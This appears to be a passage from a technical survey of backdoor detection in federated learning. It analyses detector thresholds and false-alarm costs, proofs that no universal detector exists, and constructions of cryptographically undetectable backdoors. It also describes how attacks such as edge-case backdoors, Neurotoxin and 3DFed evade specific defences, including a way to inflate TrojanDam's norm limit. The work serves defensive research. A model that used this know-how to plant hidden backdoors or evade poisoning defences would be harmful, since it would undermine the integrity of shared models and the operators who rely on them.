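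Xiang and colleagues tested whether unequal classes raise CBD's score. They trained 20 clean SVHN models with 3,000 images per class and another 20 with an extra 4,400 images of one class. The average score was 0.445 for the models with equal classes and 0.429 for the others, a difference well within what chance could produce. This is encouraging, but the largest class had only about two and a half times as many images as the others. In a simulation with alpha 0.2, a client may have no images of some classes.

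Stronger imbalance had a large effect on detectors of poisoned training images. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called SCALE-UP on handwritten digits, with nine small classes and one large one. The FPR was 17.5% when the large class was twice the size of the others, 56.8% at ten times and 84.3% at a hundred times. At two hundred times the FPR fell to 0.2%, but the TPR also fell, to 0.1%. The paper's own method uses a conformal threshold and assumes a clean calibration set from the same distribution as the training data, but a federated server has no such set.

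Clean scores also drift during training. With the threshold unchanged, BackdoorIndicator's false positive rate against the plain pixel attack was lower when the attack began later. A server that calibrated its threshold only once, early in training, would use an outdated null distribution for most of the run.

The server could instead use the models that clients return, which come from the right data and training procedure. In a round with ten clients, each model has only nine others for comparison, so its p-value cannot be below 10%. Adding models from the previous two rounds would provide enough references for a 5% test, but would also introduce some drift.

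However, some of these references may be poisoned. Suppose the server uses 100 models from the last ten rounds, ten of them poisoned, and every poisoned model scores higher than every clean one. Under CBD's rule at 5% without trimming, a new model must outscore at least 95 references to be flagged. A new poisoned model outscores all 90 clean references but must also outscore at least five of the ten poisoned ones, which it does only about 55% of the time. Earlier poisoned models can therefore keep later ones from being detected, even though the score separates the two groups perfectly.

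Trimming ten references would solve this, because the server would then catch every poisoned model with an expected FPR of about 5.5%. But if there were no attackers, the same trimming would remove ten clean references and raise the expected FPR to 14.9%. The right amount of trimming depends on the number of attackers, which the server does not know.

A detector with the correct overall FPR can still be unfair to particular clients. An average of 5% could mean that the server rejects every clean client 5% of the time, or that it rejects a tenth of them half the time and the rest never. Conformal ranking guarantees only the average. Clients with the most unusual data would receive most of the rejections, and their data may be the most useful to the federation.

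### Why the TPR remains open

All these thresholds come from clean models or from the defender's own random choices, so they contain no information about how poisoned models score, and a defender can't use them to predict the TPR. On CIFAR-10, CBD without trimming used the same threshold for all three triggers and had a measured FPR of zero, but its TPR was 100% for the chessboard trigger and 45% for the blended pattern.

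An attacker can also lower the TPR without affecting the calibration. Yi and colleagues tested an attacker who knew BEAT's harmful request and trained the model to keep refusing it when the trigger was present. The share of comparisons in which a triggered prompt scored higher than a trigger-free one fell from 99.8% to 42.6%. Calibrating on trigger-free prompts would still have given an FPR of about 5%, so the defender could not have told from the reference scores that detection had failed.

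## Proofs about detection without knowledge of the attack

Clean references can be used to set a detector's false positive rate, but they don't determine its true positive rate. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can have a guaranteed error rate against every attack when the data are as varied as images.

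### Detection as a hypothesis test

In their set-up, a fair coin decides whether a training set of N examples is clean or poisoned. Each example is an image with its label. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀. In a poisoned set, each example instead comes from the attacker's distribution P_b with probability γ. A standard algorithm trains a model on the set. The detector receives the model and some extra clean examples, and has to guess how the coin fell. Its error is

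R = ½ · FPR + ½ · (1 − TPR),

so a detector that guesses at random, flags everything or flags nothing has an error of 50%.

A universal detector must keep this error below some limit for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b. An adversary-aware detector uses knowledge or assumptions about the attack, so it only has to work for attacks consistent with that knowledge or those assumptions.

Pichler and colleagues allow only attacks whose examples differ greatly from clean ones. The total variation distance between the distributions of poisoned and clean examples must be at least 1 − β, which means that the probability of some event differs between them by at least that much. This favours the defender, because at β = 0.001 someone who knew both distributions could tell a single poisoned example from a clean one with an error of at most 0.05%.

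### A secret list of numbers

A small example shows why a universal detector still fails. Suppose a clean dataset consists of ten numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000,000, with repeats allowed. The attacker picks a secret list of 1,000 of these numbers and draws all ten from it. The total variation distance is 0.999, and a detector that has the list will almost never be wrong.

A detector that doesn't have the list can only use repeats to tell whether the ten numbers came from it. Ten draws from a list of 1,000 contain a repeat 4.4% of the time, compared with 0.005% for ten draws from the full range. If there is no repeat, every set of ten different numbers is equally likely in both cases, averaged over all possible lists. The best detector therefore has an average error of about 47.8%. Every detector has at least that much error on some list, so no detector can guarantee a lower error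 on all lists.

The proof follows the same steps. If the secret list has L entries, a universal detector's error is at least

½ · exp( −N² / (L − N) ).

With 50,000 training examples and a list of a trillion examples, the error is 49.9%. If the number of possible examples is infinite, the list can be as long as the attacker likes, and the error is exactly 50%. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, a universal detector with an error of 10% would need at least 10^3697 training examples (at β = 0.001).

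Pichler and colleagues prove this for a detector that sees the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly. A detector that sees only the trained model has less information, so it cannot do better. The bound does not depend on the number of clean references, so collecting more does not help.

However, the definition of an attack is broad. It requires P_b to differ from P₀ but does not require the trained model to misbehave. The examples on the secret list are individually ordinary, and a model trained on them may have no trigger or target class. Some attacks that defeat a universal detector would therefore do no harm.

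Pichler and colleagues also constructed an attack that does change a classifier. The data are points in a plane with two possible labels. The detector measures each point along one fixed direction and tests whether the measurements have the expected distribution. The attacker, who knows the direction, flips a point's label and moves the point so that this distribution stays the same. Poisoning about half of 150 examples changed the classifier's decision boundary, but the test raised no alarm (p = 0.24). The example shows that an attacker can defeat a known test, but not that one harmful attack can defeat every test, since a detector that used another direction might have caught this one.

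### When detection is still possible

Detection remains possible if the data can take only a few values, because the detector can count how often each one occurs. With ten possible values and a tenth of the data poisoned, the theorem for this case guarantees an error below 10% once the detector has about 26,500 examples.

Detection also remains possible if poisoned examples could never appear in clean data. A detector with a full description of what clean data can contain then needs to find only one such example. It misses the attack only if the training set contains no poison, which has probability (1 − γ)^N. An image of a car with a strange patch and the label "bird" comes close, since it would almost never appear in clean data.

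Another result is about OOD detection itself. Suppose that, for every allowed attack, a learning algorithm can use clean data alone to find a nearly optimal rule for separating clean datasets from poisoned ones. Then, given enough clean data, a detector that sees the training set can do almost as well as one that knows the attack. A federated server can't use any of these results directly, because it sees neither the clients' training data nor clean samples from the same distribution.

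### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Universal detectors fail because they have no information about what the attacker did. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that detection can fail even if the defender knows the attacker's algorithm and lacks only a secret key.

One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the check overrides the classifier's answer. The attacker can therefore alter any input slightly to change the answer. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of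 the problem's size. The construction requires only that one-way functions exist, the basic assumption of modern cryptography. It does not hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

Their other construction does withstand a reading of the weights, but covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features. In the main version, the classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos( 2π(g_i · x + b_i) ) ),

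where training sets only the output weights w_i, and g_i and b_i are random. The attacker trains the model honestly but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of the sum and so the classification. An efficient observer with all the weights and training data cannot distinguish this model from a clean one, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of problem.

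Later papers extend the result to larger networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method that ends by obfuscating the network (rewriting it so that its workings are unreadable). *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks whose first layer is random and frozen. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary pretrained image classifiers.

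| Construction | Who cannot detect it | Assumption | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Efficient observers who can only query the model | One-way functions exist | The whole model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Efficient observers with the weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard | The random numbers |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Efficient observers with the weights | Secure obfuscation exists | Training and obfuscation |
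| Bogdanov and colleagues | Any observer with the weights, except for a small advantage | None for undetectability | The random first layer |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Efficient observers with the weights | Finding a sparse signal in noise is hard | The delivered weights |

These guarantees are narrower than the word "undetectable" implies. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which differs from sending any image to a target class. They also point out that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 is weak, because someone without the key can efficiently outperform the attacker. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports that parts of the 2022 backdoor are harder to build than the theory suggests.

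Choudhary and colleagues prove that their backdoored model is indistinguishable from a harmless model with random noise added to some of its weights. They argue that a sound detector must accept the harmless model. But a federated server could reject both, since ordinary clients have no reason to add such noise.

### Theory that limits or changes the threat

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that an attacker cannot install a cryptographic trigger merely by mislabelling training examples. The attack fails if the trigger rule is too hard to learn. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender can learn the rule too by running the same training on equally many labelled examples.

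Experiments on four language models agreed with this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a sequence of numbers, the attackers' models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all the positions, both groups' accuracy stayed near 50%. However, the result concerns learning the trigger rule and does not address whether a defender can notice that a backdoor exists. A server has no labelled examples of the trigger, and a malicious client can write weights directly, which the theorem does not cover.

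In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives as an input. In their game, the attacker picks a clean function, receives a randomly chosen trigger and then alters the function to give a different answer on that trigger. The altered function may differ from the clean one on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power can almost always succeed if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. An efficient defender cannot do this for general circuits if secure obfuscation exists.

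The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose everything could swap the clean and altered functions, and the defender could not tell which was the original. A federated attacker chooses the trigger, so even the positive result does not apply directly to federated learning.

Another option is to remove backdoors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives methods for this with guarantees, but they require the correct labels to follow nearly linear, polynomial or similarly structured rules.

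### The assumption behind OOD probes

Detection with OOD probes avoids the impossibility result by assuming that a harmful backdoor changes the model's answers on unfamiliar inputs more than clean training does. This assumption makes the method adversary-aware, even though the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class. CBD's assumption about the attack is more explicit, since its guarantee covers only triggers below a certain size.

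Neither planting an association nor keeping the probes secret would be enough without this assumption. The secret-list attack does not depend on how the detector works, so hiding the detector does not weaken it. A planted association can reveal no more about the client's training data than the data themselves would, and in the theorem the detector already has all the data.

The signature backdoor violates the assumption completely. An attacker could train honestly and then add the signature check, and the returned model would produce the same outputs as an honest client's model on every probe the server could construct. To detect the backdoor, the server would have to find the check in the weights.

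A more ordinary attack, the edge-case backdoor, may partly violate this assumption. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Attack of the Tails*, using rare images such as Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". They excluded inputs that could never occur in the data because these are easier to detect. A network might learn to misclassify such planes without treating handwritten letters any differently. Li and Dai's results fit this, since edge-case updates were the hardest for BackdoorIndicator to catch. But it still caught most of them, so the assumption seems to hold to some degree for these attacks.

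Wang and colleagues also proved that checking whether a network agrees with a given correct function on every input is NP-hard, so no efficient method can handle all cases unless P = NP. This result concerns the worst case, and a server that looks for side effects on a probe set does not attempt this check.

### Limits on a practical attacker

A defender can argue that real attackers face limits these proofs ignore. A federated attacker needs a backdoor that works, survives averaging with other clients' updates and fits the server's network design. The secret-list attack does not have to produce a working backdoor. The cryptographic constructions assume a trainer who delivers a finished model, and two of them also require the trainer to control random weights that a federated server would normally choose.

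Averaging is probably the most serious obstacle for the signature backdoor, because it dilutes the attacker's changes. A signature check needs many weights to work together precisely, so dilution would probably break it. The attacker could enlarge the update to compensate, but norm clipping would prevent this.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent never changes it. If such a network became the global model, later clean training would not remove the backdoor. But honest clients could not train the model either, and the server would detect that their updates were zero.

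In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) support the reply with experiments. They argue that an update far from the honest ones stands out, while one close to them plants a backdoor so weak that a little training on clean data removes it. They tested this with an attacker who knew the defence and saw every honest update before submitting their own. Such attacks broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20. Three defences that combined filtering or robust averaging with fine-tuning on clean data withstood the attacks in every test.

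However, the fine-tuning used about 2,000 clean images from the task, which the server in BackdoorIndicator's setting does not have. Fenaux and colleagues also conjecture but do not prove that the two kinds of defence can together cover every size of update.

The reply is convincing against the cryptographic constructions, but much less so against ordinary attacks. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, edge-case backdoors survived averaging when only 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. The backdoors weakened when honest clients had similar images with correct labels, but remained fairly strong when those clients held half of the images. In Wan and colleagues' tests, 3DFed also survived averaging, and BackdoorIndicator never detected it. If those results are correct despite Li and Dai's contrary ones, an attacker can satisfy the practical limits and evade the probe without any cryptography.

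Turning the reply into a guarantee would require a proof that every update that can leave a working backdoor in the averaged model also changes the probe score by some minimum amount. None of these theorems establishes this. The 3DFed results suggest that, for BackdoorIndicator's score, such a theorem would need further restrictions on the attacker.

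## Setting the threshold when the attack's success rate and target are unknown

With clean references, a server can choose its false positive rate (FPR) but not its true positive rate (TPR), because it has no sample of scores from poisoned updates. Those scores depend on the trigger, the size of the attacker's training steps, the round in which the attack begins and how well the backdoor works. In Li and Dai's 48 attacks on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator caught between 16.8% and 99.2% of the poisoned updates, depending on the attack, with the threshold fixed at 95%.

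Standard decision theory shows what the server is missing. Let f₀(s) and f₁(s) be how common a score s is among clean and poisoned updates, and let π be the share of updates that are poisoned. If accepting a poisoned update costs C_miss and rejecting a clean one costs C_false, the server should reject an update with score s when

f₁(s) / f₀(s) > (1 − π) · C_false / (π · C_miss).

The server can estimate f₀ and perhaps C_false, but it doesn't know f₁ or π, and C_miss depends on whether the backdoor survives averaging. If false rejections and missed attacks are equally harmful and one update in ten is poisoned, rejecting an update reduces expected harm only when its score is more than nine times as common among poisoned updates as among clean ones. If one in a hundred is poisoned, the ratio has to exceed 99. No detector can guarantee a low error rate against every attack, so the server has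 to assume something about f₁. Most published methods base this assumption on simulated attacks.

### Where published thresholds come from

Li and Dai lowered BackdoorIndicator's threshold from 95% to 85% for CIFAR-100 because poisoned models score lower when there are more classes. A server could measure how far clean models' scores fall by training clean models, but it would have to train poisoned models to measure the drop in theirs.

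Li and colleagues tested five thresholds for Coward on CIFAR-10. Coward rejects updates that score below the threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Global ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 1.3% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 100.0% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 100.0% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| 15% | 100.0% | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 100.0% | 13.9% | 10.0% |

The Coward paper recommends a threshold of 5%. Assuming each run had the paper's usual 200 rounds of attack, raising the threshold from 1% to 5% caught four more poisoned updates but wrongly flagged about 23 more clean ones. Raising it from 5% to 20% caught no more poisoned updates and wrongly flagged about 200 more clean ones. The false positive rate rises fastest between 5% and 10%. This may be because a clean model that has lost the mark but kept Coward's fixed pairing of digits and classes scores about 10%. If so, a server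 operator could tell from the server's own design, without simulating an attack, that the threshold should stay well below 10%.

The sweep is less helpful for choosing between 1% and 5%, because the better threshold depends on the attack, which the server doesn't know. Global ASR is about 10% at both thresholds, the level of a clean model, so 1% would be the better choice against the attacker in the sweep. But against the attacker who imitated the mark and changed its guess every round, the TPR was only 62.5% at 5%, and lowering the threshold to 1% would let even more of those updates through.

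In *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), the choice of threshold depended on simulated attackers even more directly. The method compares updates and uses no probes. It finds the five layers in which the clients' updates disagree most in direction, groups the clients by those layers, and treats everyone outside the largest group as a suspect. Each client also has an alignment score, averaged over all rounds so far. The server clears suspects whose score is no higher than

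ε = min(ζ, median score of the suspects).

(The paper's text describes high scores as a sign of a clean client, but its algorithm treats low scores that way, and the results fit the algorithm.)

Abacha and colleagues tried five values of ζ on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Raising ζ from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the false positive rate from 24.7% to 3.7% and left the true positive rate at 99.8%. At 0.5 the true positive rate began to fall. They chose 0.4 because it was the largest value that kept the true positive rate at its maximum. They could determine this only because they knew which clients were malicious.

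The false positive rate was 5.2% to 9.1% in the main CIFAR-10 tests, higher than in the sweep, and reached 16.4% against an attacker who poisoned only the layers that the backdoor needed. In a method like this, even the false positive rate depends on the attack, because the groups and the median come from a set of clients that includes the attackers. The median also lets the server clear only about half of the suspects, so it would treat the other half as malicious even in a round without attackers.

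Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, avoided tuning to a particular attack. Their method, FedMAST, takes 22 measurements of each update's weights and combines them into several scores. In each round, the threshold for a score is

τ = median + 3 · 1.4826 · MAD,

where MAD is the median distance of the clients' scores from their median. If clean scores followed a normal curve, only about 0.13% of them would exceed τ. FedMAST rejects a client that exceeds at least two of three such thresholds, or one whose updates have drifted in a suspicious direction over many rounds.

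FedMAST's settings were chosen once as cautious defaults. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, it rejected at least 92% of the poisoned updates, but its false positive rate ranged from 4.2% to 23.8%. One reason is probably that scores from ten clients with unequal data don't follow a normal curve. The drift threshold also contributes. It is set at the 85th percentile of the clients' drift scores, so about 15% of clients exceed it by definition, unless their drift is below a fixed minimum.

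The same problem occurs when a user filters poisoned images out of a training set. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* that most filters need a threshold set by a rule of thumb or from the known share of poisoned data. Their method uses optimisation to divide the dataset into two groups without a preset threshold. A server has much less to work with, since it receives perhaps ten models in a round and often none of them is poisoned.

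### The cost of an unknown target

BackdoorIndicator has to check every class because it doesn't know which one the attacker wants. Suppose a clean model reaches the threshold on any given class with probability q, independently for each of K classes. Then

FPR = 1 − (1 − q)^K.

BackdoorIndicator's lowest FPR in the 48 attacks was 15.0%, which with ten classes implies a q of about 1.6%. A server that knew the target could ignore the other nine classes, and its FPR would fall to about 1.6%. Assuming that the classes are independent has little effect on this estimate, since q would still be 1.5% if no clean model ever reached the threshold on two classes. The estimate depends more on clean models leaning towards different classes. If most of them leaned towards "truck", knowing the target would hardly reduce the FPR when the target was "truck".

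With 100 classes, keeping the overall FPR at 5% would require a q of about 0.05%. The server would have to estimate the score that only one clean model in 2,000 reaches on a given class, and it is unlikely to have enough reference models to do so.

Random labels don't solve this problem, because they give an exact null distribution only for overall accuracy, and only for a model that never trained on those labels. With 800 probes and ten classes, such a model gets 80 labels right on average and has a less than 5% chance of getting 95 or more right, however biased it is. But its accuracy on its best class still reflects its strongest bias, which depends on the client's data.

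Overall accuracy would also be a weak signal. Suppose clean training leaves half the planted labels intact in every class, and a backdoor keeps all of them in its target class. The poisoned model's overall accuracy is then 55%, compared with 50% for a clean model, and clean models probably differ from one another by more than five percentage points.

To correct for the bias, the server could subtract, for each class, the share of images with other labels that the model puts in that class. With this correction, which neither paper tests, a model that classifies every probe as a truck would score zero. But a poisoned model may also put unfamiliar images in the target class regardless of their label, as one attacker's model did in Li and colleagues' illustration, so the correction could remove the signal along with the bias.

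Coward avoids the maximum because the server checks only the label of its own mark. As a result, it probably misses attackers who happen to choose the same label.

### Similar detection rates, different harm

Even if the server knew the TPR, it would not know how much harm the missed updates do. In a round with one attacker and nine clean clients, the poisoned update gets through with probability 1 − TPR and is then averaged with about 9 · (1 − FPR) clean ones. Its average share of the merged update is therefore about

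(1 − TPR) / (10 − 9 · FPR).

Without a defence the share is 10%. The table applies this formula to three tests of BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10.

| Test | TPR | FPR | Poisoned share | Global ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Dai, Neurotoxin, from round 400 | 44.0% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Li and colleagues, Neurotoxin, from round 1,000 | 52.5% | 31.7% | 6.6% | 79.1% |
| Li and Dai, plain training in large steps, from round 1,200 | 89.6% | 18.6% | 1.2% | 56.2% |

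In the first two tests the attacker used Neurotoxin and a blended trigger, and the poisoned updates made up nearly the same share of the average. Global ASR was three times as high in the second test, although the server caught more of the attacker's updates. The set-ups differed in several ways. Li and Dai's attacker started early, when changes in the clean updates are more likely to undo a backdoor, and their clients had more unequal data. The probes were CIFAR-100 photographs in the first test and handwritten digits in the second. We can't tell from these runs which difference mattered most.

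The third attack did far more harm than its small share suggests, probably because of the attacker's large training steps and late start.

A simple model shows why the TPR is not enough. Let S be the strength of the backdoor in the global model. Each accepted poisoned update adds g, and clean training removes a fraction d in every round:

S_next = (1 − d) · S + g · (1 if the server accepts the poisoned update, otherwise 0).

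With one attacker in every round, S averages g · (1 − TPR) / d in the long run. If g is 1 and the backdoor becomes dangerous at S = 5, the server can miss half of the poisoned updates when clean training removes 10% of the backdoor per round, but only a tenth when it removes 2%. The server cannot measure g or d. Neurotoxin is designed to lower d, and larger training steps raise g.

The TPR can also change during an attack, which the model doesn't include. *TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by BackdoorIndicator's two designers and others, reports simulations of an attacker who took part throughout training. BackdoorIndicator missed many of the early poisoned updates, and the ASR reached 40% before detection became reliable. FreqFed, which compares the frequency patterns of the updates, caught about 80% of the poisoned updates in the first 100 rounds but a smaller share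 later. Dai and colleagues explain that the missed updates gradually changed the global model, so new poisoned models stood out less from clean ones.

### How many rejections are correct

In its best test, BackdoorIndicator had a TPR of 99.2% and an FPR of 15.0%. With one attacker among ten clients, it would reject an average of 0.99 poisoned updates and 1.35 clean ones per round, so 42% of its rejections would be correct. The table gives the same calculation for other detectors and for a federation in which one update in a hundred is poisoned. FedMAST's row uses results against LGA, an attack that aligns each layer of a poisoned update with the clean ones.

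| Detector and test | TPR | FPR | Correct rejections, 1 in 10 poisoned | Correct rejections, 1 in 100 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIndicator, best test | 99.2% | 15.0% | 42% | 6% |
| Coward, alpha 0.9 | 99.0% | 3.9% | 74% | 20% |
| Coward, alpha 0.3 | 99.0% | 9.6% | 53% | 9% |
| FedSurrogate, plain attack | 99.8% | 9.1% | 55% | 10% |
| FedMAST, LGA attack | 92.3% | 23.8% | 30% | 4% |

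This assumes that the error rates stay the same when the share of attackers changes, which is doubtful for FedSurrogate and FedMAST because they compare clients with one another. Even with no attackers, a server with an FPR of 15% would reject at least one of ten clients in about 80% of rounds, so rejections alone are weak evidence of an attack.

Wrong rejections also strengthen any attack that gets through, because they raise the attacker's weight in the average. By the formula for the poisoned share, a detector in a round with one attacker does more good than harm only if

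TPR > 0.9 · FPR.

FLAME failed this test against slow-training attackers, and DeepSight narrowly failed it on average in Li and Dai's simulations.

### Which clients lose their updates

FedMAST's false alarms fell disproportionately on a few clients. In its six main experiments, five of the clients' datasets accounted for 6.5% of the clean updates but 33.2% of the false alarms. FedMAST rejected 69.2% of the clean updates from these five, compared with 13.5% of clean updates overall.

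In a run with the LGA attack and alpha 0.3, FedMAST rejected the five worst-affected clean clients 83.0% of the time and the other clean clients 19.0% of the time. Unequal class shares don't explain the difference, because the largest class made up 43.3% of the data for those five clients, close to the average of 45.9%. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that natural variation in these clients' updates resembles an attack. The drift score may also contribute, because it changes slowly, so a client above the 85th percentile in one round will probably still be above it in the next.

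Li and colleagues saw a related pattern in methods that compare updates. Clients whose updates were larger and varied more from round to round were more likely to trigger false alarms.

In the same LGA run, main-task accuracy was 95.7% before the attack and 95.3% at the end, even though the server had rejected most updates from five clean clients. Both figures come from a general test set, so they wouldn't show whether the model had become worse on those clients' own data.

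Subramanian and colleagues propose calibrating the detector separately for each client. This could reduce the repeated rejections, but a malicious client that attacked from the start would make its own poisoned updates look normal.

### Limiting the harm instead of the error rate

A defender could set a maximum tolerable global ASR instead of a target TPR, simulate a range of attacks, and choose the most lenient threshold that keeps global ASR below that maximum for all of them. For the attack in Coward's sweep, this gives a threshold of 1%, because global ASR stays at a clean model's level and fewer clean clients lose their updates. This approach also avoids wasting effort on weak attacks, such as the Chameleon attack that BackdoorIndicator mostly missed but that had limited success even without a defence.

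The limit is reliable only if the simulated attacks resemble the real ones. Judging by Li and Dai's tests, BackdoorIndicator would have seemed safe against 3DFed, but it never detected that attack in Wan and colleagues' simulation. Without client data, the server can't simulate its own federation accurately, and it can't measure the attack's success rate during training to check whether the limit holds.

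### Combining evidence from several rounds

The server could wait until a client has looked suspicious several times. BackdoorIndicator records which class caused each alarm, so the server could require three alarms in a row for the same class. If a clean client's alarms were independent and spread evenly over ten classes, an FPR of 15% would give

0.15 · 0.015 · 0.015 ≈ 0.00003,

or about one chance in 30,000. At a TPR of 99.2%, an attacker with a fixed target would trigger all three alarms 97.6% of the time.

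The independence assumption is optimistic. The client that Li and colleagues followed gives it some support, since that client's highest-scoring class kept changing. But a client whose data give its model a strong, lasting bias would trigger the same alarm repeatedly. Averaging over rounds removes random variation but not stable differences between clients.

FedMAST's results show both the benefit and this limitation. Subramanian and colleagues removed parts of the method and repeated the LGA attack:

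| Version | TPR | FPR | Global ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% | 23.0% | 1.2% |
| Without the drift score | 29.6% | 25.0% | 24.1% |
| Drift measured in single rounds, ignoring its direction | 34.6% | 28.5% | 22.7% |
| Without stored history | 67.5% | 18.2% | 5.7% |

The drift score accounts for most of the detections. The third version both combines rounds and tracks direction, so it doesn't show how much each change helps. The false positive rate stays high in every version, which suggests that evidence from more rounds makes this attack easier to catch but does little to stop FedMAST from rejecting clean clients.

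Waiting also gives the attacker time. FedMAST uses the drift score only after a client has taken part five times, which takes about 50 rounds on average when the server picks ten of 100 clients per round. An attacker who returns under a new identity has no history, and Subramanian and colleagues leave that case to future work.

FedMAST's main experiments also began with 50 rounds of history known to be free of attacks. In a test without this history, FedMAST accepted the poisoned updates in its two warm-up rounds, and the attack success rate rose to about 20%, but it rejected all 98 poisoned updates that followed.

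### Reducing weights instead of rejecting clients

A less drastic response is to give suspicious clients a smaller weight. FedSurrogate gives trusted clients a weight of 1, cleared suspects a weight of 0.7, and clients it considers malicious a weight of 0.3. Before including a client it considers malicious, the server replaces the five most suspicious layers of that client's model with those of the most similar trusted client. Abacha and colleagues found that clearing suspects improved main-task accuracy by 1.56 percentage points, more than any other part of the method.

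False alarms do less harm if the server reduces the weights of flagged clients instead of rejecting their updates. Suppose it wrongly flags four of nine clean clients and misses the only attacker. The attacker's share of the total weight is 1/6, or about 17%, if the server rejects the flagged updates, and 1/7.2, or about 14%, if it reduces their weights from 1 to 0.3.

The disadvantage is that an attacker the server has correctly identified also keeps some influence. One flagged attacker alongside nine trusted clients would contribute 0.3/9.3, or 3.2%, of the average. In the third BackdoorIndicator test above, poisoned updates made up only about 1.2% of the average over the whole attack, and the ASR was still 56.2%. Lowering the weight is not enough, so FedSurrogate depends on replacing the layers that carry the backdoor. It kept the ASR below 2.6% against three attackers who targeted particular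 layers or disguised their updates, two of them designed with knowledge of the defence. It also needs attackers to be a clear minority. With 35% of clients malicious the ASR was below 1.6%, but with 45% it was 74.9%.

As a fallback in suspicious rounds, FedMAST also takes the median of the accepted updates for each weight, so a single extreme value has little effect. It used the median in 98% of the rounds with an LGA attack and in every round with a split trigger. Its low ASR therefore comes partly from the median and partly from detection.

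### TrojanDam's defence without detection

Dai and colleagues concluded that a server can't reliably catch every poisoned update over a long training run, so they designed TrojanDam to work without identifying attackers. It is based on the idea that many of a network's weights matter little for the main task. Clean training rarely changes these weights, so a backdoor stored there survives averaging. In one simulation of Neurotoxin, an attack that exploits this, an attacker who avoided 10% of the weights reached an attack success rate of 66.4% after 80 rounds, more than twice the rate for plain training.

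Before each round, the server trains the global model on two sets of OOD images. It adds random noise to one set and gives those images random labels, with new noise and labels each round. The other set stands in for the clients' photographs and is labelled with the global model's predictions. The server changes only the small share of the network's image filters whose gradients respond most to the randomly labelled images. This training is meant to bring the neglected weights into use so that clean clients' training also changes them and works against the backdoor. In a test on a single network, training on a mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and randomly labelled OOD images left far more weights with large gradients than training on either kind alone.

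The experiments in Coward and BackdoorIndicator suggest that this might also work because training on the random labels should tend to overwrite the backdoor. With ten classes, about nine in ten of the labels differ from the attacker's target, though the remaining tenth could help preserve the backdoor. Because the labels change every round, the server doesn't build up a lasting association of its own.

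Dai and colleagues report that TrojanDam suppressed backdoors better than several detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EMNIST. TrojanDam has no detection threshold and excludes no clients, so those with unusual data keep their influence. But it also doesn't identify attackers, who can continue for as long as training lasts. It assumes that at most half of the clients in a round are malicious, whereas BackdoorIndicator doesn't need an honest majority.

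TrojanDam still limits the length of updates, but the way it sets the limit looks like a weakness. After each round, the server calculates the average length of all the updates it received, including the attacker's, and shortens any longer update to that average. The attacker can therefore raise the limit as far as it likes by sending a longer update. For example, if nine clean updates have length 1 and the attacker sends one of length 91, the average is 10, so the attacker's shortened update is still ten times as long as a clean one. The median length, which FLAME uses, would be 1 in this example however long the attacker's update was.
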